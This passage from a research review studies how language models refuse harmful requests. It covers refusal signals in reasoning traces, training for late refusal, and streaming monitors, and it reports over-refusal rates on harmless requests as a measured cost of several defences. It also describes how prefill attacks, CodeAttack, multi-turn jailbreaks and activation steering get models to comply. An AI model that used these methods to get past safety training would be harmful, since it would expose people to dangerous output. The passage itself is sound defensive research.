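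Some of Ri and colleagues' own results also show that the start of the thinking can change the outcome. When they inserted a five-word safety reminder at the start of Olmo's thinking, its rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 71% to 31%. Its refusals of harmless requests rose from 21% to 49%, so the reminder mostly made the model refuse more requests of both kinds. Even so, the changes show that the outcome for some requests was not fixed before the thinking began.

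### Separating the trace from the model's internal state

The reasoning trace could affect the answer through its text, or it could merely reflect an internal state that controls the answer directly. *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, first version, 2025) reports that changing activations only at the thinking tokens was enough to control the final answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

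Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two routes in the same model. They took 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused and steered its activations away from refusal, while keeping, removing or rewriting the trace:

| Steering during the answer | Trace | Requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
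| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

Steering the model without changing its trace made it answer 39% of the requests. With the steering removed, the rewritten trace made it answer 48%. With both, it answered 94%.

The study concludes from the 70% figure that the original trace actively supported refusal. But some of the rise could come from removing the trace itself, and testing that would require a condition with neither a trace nor steering. The model had refused all 100 requests, so their original traces presumably led towards refusal, and the result doesn't mean that thinking makes this model safer in general.

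### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, reached a different conclusion by tracking a refusal signal through the whole trace. They trained a refusal probe to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmless requests that it answered, using the final-layer state at the last token of the closing template, just before the answer. The probe was over 95% accurate on new examples.

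They then applied the probe at every token. In several poorly aligned models, including the two distilled models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, the score rose and stayed high for most of the thinking, at about the same level as in better-aligned models of the same family. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, in the closing template. In better-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, the drop was small or absent.

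Yin and colleagues call the drop a refusal cliff. They conclude that these models intend to refuse while thinking but lose that intention just before they answer.

The probe can't support this conclusion by itself, because its training data included no harmful requests that the model answered and no harmless ones that it refused. Its score could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both. The high score during the thinking may reflect only that the subject is harmful, while the score at the closing template, where the team trained the probe, may better reflect the coming answer. The score would then drop even if the model was going to comply all along. Training the probe at one position and applying it at others makes the plateau even harder to interpret.

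The team also looked for attention heads that cause the drop. They took each head's output $\Delta h$ at the closing template, set the other heads in its layer to zero, and passed the result through the probe without its final conversion to a probability:

$$s = w^\top \Delta h + b.$$

A low score means the head pushes the probe's reading away from refusal. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative effects, and the team named them refusal suppression heads. The two unmodified distilled models gave harmful answers to 19% to 38% of the requests in the two test sets. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced this rate to below 10%.

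The ablation is causal evidence that the heads reduce refusal. It is weaker evidence about the closing template, because the method as described scales a head's output at every position and could also change the thinking. The team tested the ablation only on harmful requests, so the heads may also be necessary for answering harmless ones.

When Yin and colleagues cut the thinking short and inserted the closing template, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. Something in the preceding thinking therefore contributes to compliance, rather than the closing template alone. In most of Ri and colleagues' models, compliance also tended to rise with more thinking.

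### How far the three results fit together

The designs differ enough to explain much of the disagreement:

| | First thinking token | Opening sentence | Closing template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | Mostly jailbreaks, plus harmless requests that sound risky | Harmful or borderline requests with mixed outcomes | Plain harmful requests and jailbreaks |
| Models with the clearest result | All four tested | Two distilled models | Poorly aligned models, including the same two |
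| Outcome label | Vote of four guard models | Harmfulness score from a judge model | A guard model, with refusal phrases used to train the probe |
| Predictive evidence | Probe at the first token | None needed for the sentence test | Drop in the probe's score |
| Causal evidence | Turning thinking on, inserting a reminder | Changing the opening sentence | Disabling heads, cutting the thinking short |

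The results for the first thinking token and the opening sentence are compatible. Across many requests, the prompt usually makes one outcome much more likely, and a probe can read which. For the minority of requests that could go either way, the opening sentence of the trace can decide. If $q_m$ is the refusal rate after trace $m$ and $\bar q$ is the average over traces for one request, the total variation splits into two parts:

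$$\bar q(1-\bar q) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[q_m(1-q_m)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_m(q_m).$$

Continuation variance is four times the first term on the right. It is zero for a request where half the traces always lead to refusal and the other half always lead to compliance, even though the request alone gives no indication of which will happen. All the variation is then in the second term, which is where the traces Yamaguchi and colleagues chose differ.

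The refusal cliff may also fit with what Ri and colleagues found at the end of the trace. Their $J$ measures how different the two groups are, while the probe that Yin and colleagues used gives a score. If most harmful requests score high during the thinking whatever the outcome, the groups will be hard to separate there, but they will separate again if only the compliant ones drop at the closing template. Ri and colleagues saw the same pattern of high, low, then high $J$ in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models with a cliff. But nobody has applied both measures to the same traces, so this explanation is untested.

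Both Ri and colleagues and Yamaguchi and colleagues graded only the final answer, so a run counts as a refusal even if the model gives harmful instructions in its thinking before refusing. Several models did this in the prefill tests by Struppek and colleagues.

### Where does the refusal signal drop?

It is harder to reconcile Yin and colleagues' finding of a cliff at the closing template with *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which found that the refusal signal drops at the first thinking token. Yang, Yu and colleagues studied the two distilled models in which Yin and colleagues found the cliff, along with a 14-billion-parameter one. They took refusal directions from attention heads in ordinary chat models of the same family and measured how strongly the reasoning models' states aligned with them. During the prompt, the signal in the reasoning models partly tracked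 that in the chat models. At the first thinking token, it fell sharply in the reasoning models but stayed strong in the chat models.

They also intervened at that token. Starting the thinking with a single safety-related word cut the rate of harmful answers from 37% to 4% in the distilled Llama model and from 49% to 20% in the distilled Qwen model. Adding a refusal direction at the first token had a similar effect. These results show that the start of the thinking influences the outcome but, as with Deng and colleagues' safety heads, they don't show that a weakened signal caused the harmful answers in the first place.

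The two studies may have measured different things. If Yin and colleagues' probe mainly detects harmfulness during the thinking, its score could stay high after the push towards refusal has gone. *First Token Matters* takes its directions from heads selected for their role in safety, and these directions may track refusal more closely. On this account, the model would lose the push towards refusal when it starts to think but continue to represent the request as harmful, and Yin and colleagues' probe would show the loss only at the closing template. Alternatively, the directions from the chat models may fit the distilled models less well once the thinking begins, in which case the early drop would be a measurement error.

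Researchers could compare these explanations by applying both measures to the same traces, including those from harmful requests the model answers and harmless ones it refuses. They could also disable the suppression heads only at the closing template, leaving the thinking unchanged. If refusals returned, the model could still have refused at the end of its thinking. Researchers could also interrupt the thinking at successive earlier points and let the model either answer immediately or finish thinking first. Differences between the two outcomes would show how much the remaining thinking changes the decision.

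## Can training teach a model to refuse after it has started to answer?

A model may rarely refuse in the middle of an answer because the refusals it learned from nearly always come at the start. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) call this pattern refusal position bias. In the published version, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 800 attack prompts and found refusal words in 480 answers. In 478 of those, the words appeared within the first five tokens.

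If models continue harmful answers because their training data lacks examples of refusing partway through, developers can write such examples. Researchers proposed three ways to do this in 2024. Later methods train the model's internal signals directly or try to improve its decision at the start of the answer.

### Three early training examples

Qi and colleagues wanted safety training to reach beyond the first few tokens. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that place a refusal $r$ to a request $x$ after the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, with the loss

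$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

Half the time $k$ was zero, as in an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The training data included only 256 harmful requests, along with harmless requests paired with the model's own original answers to keep its other behaviour stable.

Yuan and colleagues' method, Decoupled Refusal Training or DeRTa, has a nearly identical loss and adds another:

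$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t}).$$

The added sum trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next token at every position of the harmful answer. A 200-token answer therefore gives the model one example of switching to refusal under the first loss and 200 under the second.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, instead taught models to write a special reset token, which makes the software discard everything before it. The table shows an invented example of each method, for the request to break into a neighbour's email account:

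| Method | Harmful text in the example | What the model learns to write next | Where it learns to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qi and colleagues | "To get into the account, first" | "I cannot help with that." | After a random number of tokens, up to 100 |
| DeRTa's added loss | "To", then "To get", then "To get into", and so on | "Sorry", each time | At every position |
| Reset token | "To get into the account, first" | The reset token, then "I cannot help with that." | Once a classifier rates the text so far as unsafe |

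In all three methods the harmful text serves only as context. The loss leaves it out, so the model doesn't learn to write it.

### Does practice at refusing late help?

Training on Qi and colleagues' examples made the model much more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of its answer. With five supplied tokens, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. On the same requests, the success rate of attacks that append an optimised string fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

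These openings often stop partway through a sentence, so the results suggest that models' usual failure to refuse mid-sentence results at least partly from how they were trained. However, the test openings were all shorter than the longest ones in training, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that existing alignment fails against much longer openings, such as those of 500 tokens.

DeRTa's ablation shows what refusing at every position adds. These are attack success rates for Llama-3-70B, which Yuan and colleagues trained from the base model:

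| Training | CompletingAttack | CodeAttack | Average of six attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusals | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70.6% |
| With refusals after harmful openings | 25.0% | 88.0% | 47.3% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 5.0% | 28.0% | 14.6% |
| With both | 4.0% | 21.5% | 8.8% |

CompletingAttack presents the request as a text to continue. Training on refusals that follow harmful openings, which is essentially Qi and colleagues' method, greatly reduced its success. The same training had no effect on CodeAttack, in which the harmful request emerges only as the model completes some code. CodeAttack is close to a true stop-signal delay, because the reason to refuse appears after the model has started to answer. The loss at every position was what reduced this attack's success.

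Yuan and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, using the same safe and harmful answers. CodeAttack still succeeded 87.5% of the time, so including harmful answers in the training data doesn't explain the improvement on its own.

The trained models did refuse later in their answers. When training applied the loss at every position, 22.3% of the safe answers contained refusal words after the 30th token. The models also usually stopped before the delivery point, since counting any harmful step as a failure raised the average attack success rate only from 8.8% to 9.5%.

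The training also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. On XSTest, the refusal rate for safe questions that sound dangerous rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Part of the safety gain may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse rather than from recognising harm during the answer.

Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data reduced over-refusal to 18.0%, while the average attack success rate rose only to 13.2%. Most of the safety gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on refusing indiscriminately. But Yuan and colleagues measured over-refusal on the remaining XSTest examples, which closely resemble the ones they added, so the model might still refuse too many other borderline requests.

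### Taking back what the model has written

With a reset token, a model only needs to stop before the user sees harmful content, rather than before it writes any. It can therefore withdraw harmful text it has already written, provided the software holds that text back. If the software shows each word as the model writes it, the reset may come too late. On an open-weight model, the person running the software can read the discarded text anyway.

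Zhang and colleagues wanted the model to reset early, but only after the text contained some sign of harm. To build their examples, they cut each unsafe answer at random points until Llama Guard 2 rated the fragment unsafe. Fine-tuning on these examples had little effect, and Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety prompts.

They then used DPO to favour resetting over continuing an unsafe answer, and to favour finishing a safe answer over resetting and writing an unsafe one. Llama now reset on 49.9% of the prompts and gave unsafe answers to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model that had the same stages of training without the reset token. For Gemma-2-2B, the unsafe rate was 6.1% with the reset token and 10.8% without it.

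The Llama model without resets was unsafe on only about one prompt in 20, so most of the resets can't have prevented a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes reset after safe text. On the safety prompts, this delayed the first useful token by about a second on average and cut useful output per second by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of the delay and kept safety at a similar level. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests, and general helpfulness changed little.

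Discarding a whole answer is also wasteful when only one phrase is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains a model to go back to any earlier point and replace the harmful text. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs a label for the type of violation, then a token that specifies how far to go back.

### HARC's training objective

The HARC method trains internal signals as well as text. Chua and colleagues designed it after finding that some attacks suppress signals of harm or refusal in the prompt but that these signals are readable again during the answer. The objective has four terms:

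$$L = L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{answer}} + 10\,L_{\text{preserve}} + L_{\text{refuse}}.$$

**Coupling at the prompt.** Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the state at the instruction's last token and the harmfulness direction. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the similarity between the state at a later template token and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the loss is

$$\max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}}).$$

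If the harmfulness reading is 0.6 and the refusal reading is 0.1, the loss is $0 + 0.4$, and training raises the refusal reading. For a harmless request, the loss is $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$, which penalises any positive reading.

The same formulas measure coupling in the answer when applied to the average state over the first 32 answer tokens, using the harmfulness and refusal directions for the answer.

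The term meant to preserve benign behaviour is the KL divergence between the original and the trained model's predictions on answers to harmless requests. Chua and colleagues give it ten times the weight of the other terms because they consider general capability the easiest thing to damage.

**Explicit refusal.** The last term is the ordinary training loss on written refusals of harmful requests.

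Training changed a small set of added weights and applied the coupling terms to two to four late layers. The directions shift as the model changes, so the team recomputed them every 200 steps.

"Coupling" is a slightly misleading name, because the formula raises the two readings separately and nothing in it makes one depend on the other, though the two directions did become more similar in the trained layers. It is also unclear how much practice HARC gives the model at stopping an answer it has started. The training data pair harmful requests with refusals, so the answer term may mostly shape the opening of a refusal, with no harmful answer for the model to break off.

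### What HARC achieved

Chua and colleagues report that HARC cut average attack success across four kinds of attack 4.67-fold on Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.430 to 0.092) and 4.75-fold on Qwen-2.5-7B (from 0.632 to 0.133). Their "attack success rate" is an average harmfulness score. A judge model rates each answer from 1 to 5, and the team rescales the average to run from 0 to 1. The number of successful attacks may therefore not have fallen by the same factor.

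Over-refusal was low, and average capability hardly changed. On the safe XSTest prompts, refusals fell from 10.9% to 3.5% for Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% for Qwen. On CoCoNot, another over-refusal test, the rate rose slightly for Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%, and fell for Qwen, from 9.4% to 4.2%.

Results were less favourable for the larger models. On Llama-3.1-70B, HARC reduced the harmfulness score from 0.618 to 0.064, but CoCoNot refusals rose from 2.0% to 7.4%. On Qwen-2.5-72B, the harmfulness score fell from 0.523 to 0.148, while CoCoNot refusals rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

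The ablation shows whether coupling in the answer adds anything. Average harmfulness here covers three of the attacks:

| Training | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: XSTest refusals | Qwen: harmfulness | Qwen: XSTest refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal and preservation only | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| Adding prompt coupling | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| Adding answer coupling | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
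| Adding both | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Either kind of coupling made the models safer than having neither. But adding answer coupling to prompt coupling didn't make Llama any safer and made Qwen slightly less safe. It did reduce mistaken refusals, though on Llama the drop from 3.9% to 3.5% is about one request.

Chua and colleagues added answer coupling to catch attacks such as CodeAttack that suppress the signals in the prompt. Used alone, it gave the best CodeAttack score on Llama (0.220, compared with 0.270 for prompt coupling), but prompt coupling did better on Qwen. Combining the two gave the weakest defence of the three against CodeAttack on both models. HARC's success is therefore poor evidence that training at answer positions lets a model stop after it has started to answer. The attacks changed only the user's prompts, so the tests don't show how HARC handles an answer whose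 opening has been supplied.

### Why a probable refusal may not be enough

*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (ICML 2026) reports a weakness in training models on refusals that follow harmful openings. It finds that after such training, refusal can dominate the next-token probabilities while harmful continuations remain highly ranked.

Training changes a model little when the model already predicts the target token well. The gradient for any other token's score equals that token's probability, so once the refusal token has a probability of 99%, the other tokens share the remaining 1% and training barely changes their scores or their order. A model can therefore appear firmly committed to refusal under ordinary sampling while still ranking a harmful continuation above most other text.

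The proposed remedy, PRESTO, penalises attention to the harmful opening during training. If later positions draw less on that text, the model should be less likely to continue it. Across three open-weight models, PRESTO improved the average StrongREJECT score, which measures how harmful the answers are, by up to 4.7 times. This figure is unrelated to HARC's similar one.

Ignoring the opening could also make a model miss clues in its own answer that a request is harmful. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recognised the request in the bomb puzzle only from its own restatement. Tests with requests whose harm emerges during the answer would show whether PRESTO has this effect.

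### An explicit decision before the answer

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) accepts that the first tokens largely determine the answer and uses them for an explicit decision. Before each reply, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, followed by the label "comply" or "refuse". This gives the model more computation before it commits, without requiring it to stop partway through an answer.

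The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. It trains Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on equal numbers of these conversations and harmless ones, and rewards only the final turn. One version rewards the model if its label correctly reflects whether the conversation is harmful and a reply follows. Without the second condition, the model could earn the reward by writing only "refuse". Another version uses a separate judge model to grade the reply and allows a third label for redirecting the user safely.

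| Model and version | Safe replies to attacks | XSTest refusals | XSB refusals | MT-Bench (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 6.20 |
| Llama, instructions only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% | 5.61 |
| Llama, trained on the label | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% | 5.86 |
| Llama, trained with a judge | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% | 5.21 |
| Qwen, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% | 6.08 |
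| Qwen, instructions only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% | 7.33 |
| Qwen, trained on the label | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% | 7.36 |
| Qwen, trained with a judge | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% | 6.96 |

XSB is another set of harmless requests that may look risky, and MT-Bench rates conversation quality. Both models trained on the label refused more than half of the XSB requests, though the paper calls the rise in over-refusal modest. It also reports almost unchanged scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Those tests did not use the chat format or the assessment, so they can't show whether writing an assessment first makes the model's ordinary answers worse.

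The decision contributed much more to safety than the assessment. When the developers removed the decision label from the Llama version that has a judge, safety fell on every test set, and on attacks written by people it fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less.

Another test, using 104 attack conversations, replaced the model's own assessment and label with fixed ones. Forcing "refuse" made even the untrained models safe every time. Forcing "comply" made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained ones remained far safer. Training had therefore changed how they wrote the reply as well as which label they chose.

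This protection is limited. When the developers forced a "refuse" label and then supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply, a handful of tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model's safety lasted for more tokens and declined gradually, while the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than the untrained one. Having a model decide at the start whether to refuse therefore doesn't replace training it to refuse partway through an answer.

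### What each strategy costs

The methods faced different attacks and graders, so their success rates don't give a fair ranking. The changes within each row are more informative:

| Strategy and model | Measure of harm | XSTest refusals | General quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse later: Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 57.0% → 4.5% (40 supplied tokens) | — | AlpacaEval 51.8% → 49.5% |
| Refuse anywhere: DeRTa, Llama-3-70B | 70.6% → 8.8% (six attacks) | 18.8% → 64.0% | Average of three tests 81.9 → 81.4 |
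| Withdraw the answer: reset token, Llama-3-8B | 5.2% → 1.5% (plain requests) | — | MT-Bench 6.68 → 7.12 |
| Strengthen both signals: HARC, Llama-3.1-8B | Score 0.430 → 0.092 (four attacks) | 10.9% → 3.5% | Average of five tests 0.668 → 0.670 |
| Decide first: *ShallowDefend*, trained on the label, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1% → 9.6% (multi-turn attacks) | 10.0% → 20.4% | MT-Bench 6.20 → 5.86 |

Refusing at any position has a built-in risk, because each token is another chance for a false alarm. If a model had a 0.1% chance of wrongly refusing at each token, the chance of at least one false refusal in a 300-token answer would be

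$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 26\%.$$

A model that can refuse at any token needs a very low error rate per token to avoid wrongly cutting off long harmless answers, even though its errors are unlikely to be independent. Deciding only once, at the start, keeps these errors from accumulating, but *ShallowDefend* shows that a single decision can also be too cautious. HARC's results suggest that small models can become safer without over-refusing more, and DeRTa's suggest that borderline examples can remove much of the over-refusal.

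Training a model to decide better at the start may be enough for plainly harmful requests, but not when the attacker supplies the opening of the answer, which bypasses that decision. Defending against CodeAttack requires the most flexibility, because a model trained to stop after fixed harmful openings may not recognise harm that emerges from code.

Developers could combine these methods, but the combination isn't always safer than one method alone. When Chua and colleagues applied DPO after HARC, Llama's harmfulness score fell further, from 0.092 to 0.015, while its CoCoNot refusals rose from 8.1% to 19.5%. Qwen's harmfulness score was higher with both methods (0.260) than with HARC alone (0.133).

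## Which checks during generation stop harmful output in time?

A model that stops itself must do so before its commitment point. Software outside the model can act later, at any time before the delivery point, because it can cut off an answer that the model would otherwise have finished. If the software also holds the text back, as with a reset token, it only has to act before the user sees the harmful content.

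External checks therefore have an easier task than late-refusal training or Head Competition Steering, which must change what the model writes. But they have to detect harm in an unfinished answer without stopping too many harmless answers.

### Giving the model another chance to refuse

*Any-Depth Alignment*, published in October 2025 by researchers at ByteDance and three American universities, describes a check based on models being most likely to refuse directly after the assistant header. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the answer so far to a side branch, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the new text begins with a refusal, the software shows the refusal and ends the answer. Otherwise, it discards the branch and continues the original answer.

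The paper calls this version "rethinking". It needs no training, and with a check every 100 tokens, the model writes at most about 20% more tokens. In a second version, the model writes no extra tokens. The software adds the header, reads the model's internal state at one of the header's tokens and applies a linear probe, which the researchers train once for each model. If the probe detects harm, the software stops the answer.

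To test both versions on long harmful openings, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and the researchers gave the first part of each answer to other models as a prefill. On AdvBench, a 25-token prefill reduced refusal from nearly 100% to below 10% in models without the defence. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens. Models trained on Qi and colleagues' late refusals did better with short prefills, but refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens. With the probe, refusal stayed close to 100% at every length up to 2,500 tokens.

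These are the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B with 500 supplied tokens. The last column covers safe requests from XSTest:

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT | XSTest, refused or flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Late-refusal training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Self-reflection | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 20.6% |
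| Llama Guard 4 12B | 94.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% | 8.6% |
| Rethinking | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Header probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.4% |

In self-reflection, the model is prompted to judge whether its previous response was harmful. This caught more harmful openings than rethinking did, but raised over three times as many false alarms. Granite Guardian, like Llama Guard, is a separate classifier.

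The figures in the XSTest column measure different things. The first is how often Gemma itself refuses. The paper describes the figure for late-refusal training as an increase over that rate, and the others appear to count only the check's false alarms. Users of the system with the probe would still get Gemma's own mistaken refusals. On seven ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the probe's false-alarm rate was at most 1.8%.

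### How much the prefill results show

The refusal rates aren't fully comparable either. For the models without a check, the researchers searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Phrase matching can misclassify responses, and this search would also miss a refusal that started at token 60. For the classifiers and the probe, "refusal" means only that the check flagged the text. Grading errors might explain the gap between 91% and 99%, but the gap between 0.4% and 100% is far too large for that.

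Another problem is that the probe's harmful training examples came from the same kind of jailbroken GPT model as the test openings, while its harmless examples came from two public collections. The probe could partly have learned to recognise that model's style. The researchers' tests with attack prompts are better evidence, because there each model wrote its own harmful answers. These are the average success rates of four kinds of attack on 50 AdvBench requests, with a check every 25 tokens:

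| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Header probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

The probe did well on all five models, so style alone can't explain its success. Rethinking depends on how readily the model refuses, and it failed more than half the time on Ministral.

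Neither test measures whether the check came in time. In the prefill test, the attacker had written 500 tokens of harmful text before the check ran. In the attack-prompt test, an attack counted as failed if any check flagged the answer, even if the answer had already given the harmful content. The paper acknowledges that some harmful tokens may reach the user before the cut-off.

The probe is also fast because it reuses results the model has already stored for earlier tokens. A check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, while a separate guard model that rereads everything takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token answer. The probe requires access to the model's internals, but rethinking can work through an interface. The researchers approximated rethinking for Claude Sonnet 4 by adding another assistant turn after the prefill, which restored the refusal rate to at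 least 90%. As with other filters, anyone running an open-weight model can switch the check off.

### Why harm is easier to read at the header

The researchers trained probes on the same conversations at two positions, the inserted header and the last token the model had written. In every model family they tested, the header probes were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out examples, and the probes at the last written token were consistently less accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B, as answers grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to separate at the header but harder at the last written token.

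*Any-Depth Alignment* attributes this to safety training, which repeatedly trains the model to decide at the header whether to refuse. The state at the header therefore combines evidence from everything before it. The state at an ordinary answer token instead serves to predict the next word, and may mostly reflect the current word and its grammar. Chang and colleagues' harmfulness readings at the end of the instruction similarly depended on the current token.

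Having the same token at every reading must help, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because a newline is also the same every time and harm was much harder to read at an inserted newline than at any of the header's special tokens. In Gemma, a set of features linked to refusal stayed almost inactive throughout a harmful passage and became active when the researchers inserted the header. That analysis used one prompt and tools from the base version of the model.

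The finding appears to conflict with Chua and colleagues, who could read harm and refusal from the average state over the first 32 answer tokens. It also seems to conflict with Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, who describe how Anthropic uses linear probes on the tokens of an exchange to screen for harmful content. Their probe produces a score at every token, but they average it over a sliding window of $M$ tokens:

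$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(w^\top h_{t-k} + b\big).$$

Averaging explains most of the apparent conflict. If each token's score contains a small signal of harm and a lot of unrelated variation, a single score is unreliable, but averaging over many tokens partly cancels the variation. If the variation were independent from token to token, averaging over 16 tokens would reduce its typical size to a quarter. Cunningham and colleagues introduced the averaging window because one token with a misleadingly high score could otherwise flag a whole answer.

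The results conflict with the stronger claim in *Any-Depth Alignment* that the safety signal is overwhelmingly concentrated in the header rather than in the written tokens. The paper compared the header with only one written token at a time. Researchers would have to compare it with an average over a window of written tokens, on the same answers, to find out whether the header has a real advantage.

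Averaging over a window of tokens adds a delay. If harmful content begins at token 60 and the window covers 16 tokens, the average at token 60 includes 15 harmless tokens and only one harmful one. The window doesn't consist entirely of harmful tokens until token 75. The header probe doesn't have this delay, but it only takes a reading when the software inserts a header.

### Monitors that judge unfinished answers

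A separate monitor can read the text as the model writes it. The obvious approach is to take a classifier for complete answers and run it on every partial one, but this works badly. Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, compared it with a monitor they had trained for partial answers, the Streaming Content Monitor. All the models in this table are versions of Qwen2.5. The scores are macro F1, which combines missed harmful answers and false alarms into one number out of 100:

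| Model size | Complete answers | Same method on partial answers | Streaming Content Monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

False alarms caused most of the drop in the middle column. On partial answers, the 7-billion-parameter classifier flagged 37% of the harmless ones, compared with 2% for the Streaming Content Monitor.

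Training such a monitor requires labels that show where the harm begins. Li and colleagues had a language model label each sentence in about 29,000 answers, then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words in harmful sentences as harmful. This rule is crude, because most of those words are harmless by themselves, but the labels show roughly where the harmful passages are. The monitor stops an answer after it has flagged $k$ tokens. As $k$ rose from 1 to 10, the share of flagged answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

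The monitor caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it needed 18% of an answer, or about 75 words, since the harmful answers in the dataset average about 416 words. Harmful words were spread fairly evenly through the answers, so many answers must have contained some before the monitor stopped them. A percentage of the whole answer can't show whether the monitor stopped it before the delivery point.

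*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) uses a better measure of timing. Its test set has 813 unsafe answers with the first unsafe sentence marked, and a halt is on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. The paper's monitor, StreamGuard, halted 92.6% of the answers on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, an earlier monitor, halted 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%. Both raised false alarms on about 4.5% of harmless answers to alarming-sounding requests.

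A halt can count as "on time" even after a whole harmful sentence has appeared. The unsafe sentence was also the first one in 91% of the answers, so a monitor could score well by judging only the request and stopping the answer at once.

Unlike most monitors, StreamGuard estimates how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. Qwen3Guard-Stream, for example, learns to recognise the point at which the text has become unsafe. To create StreamGuard's training targets, the team generated 16 continuations of each partial answer and averaged their harmfulness scores. The same resampling method is used to find commitment points. A monitor of this kind could stop an answer after the model has committed to complying but before it has delivered anything harmful.

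However, the continuations came from four Llama and Qwen models, so StreamGuard learns what those models would typically write next. The model it monitors might be much more or less likely to refuse. Forecasting also lets developers choose explicitly how cautious the monitor should be. Training on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average raised on-time halts to 95.1% and false alarms to 6.8%.

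### Holding text back until a check has finished

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor to check an answer one sentence at a time, and shows each sentence only after it passes. The model writes the next sentence while the monitor checks the current one. Across five test sets, the monitor detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point.

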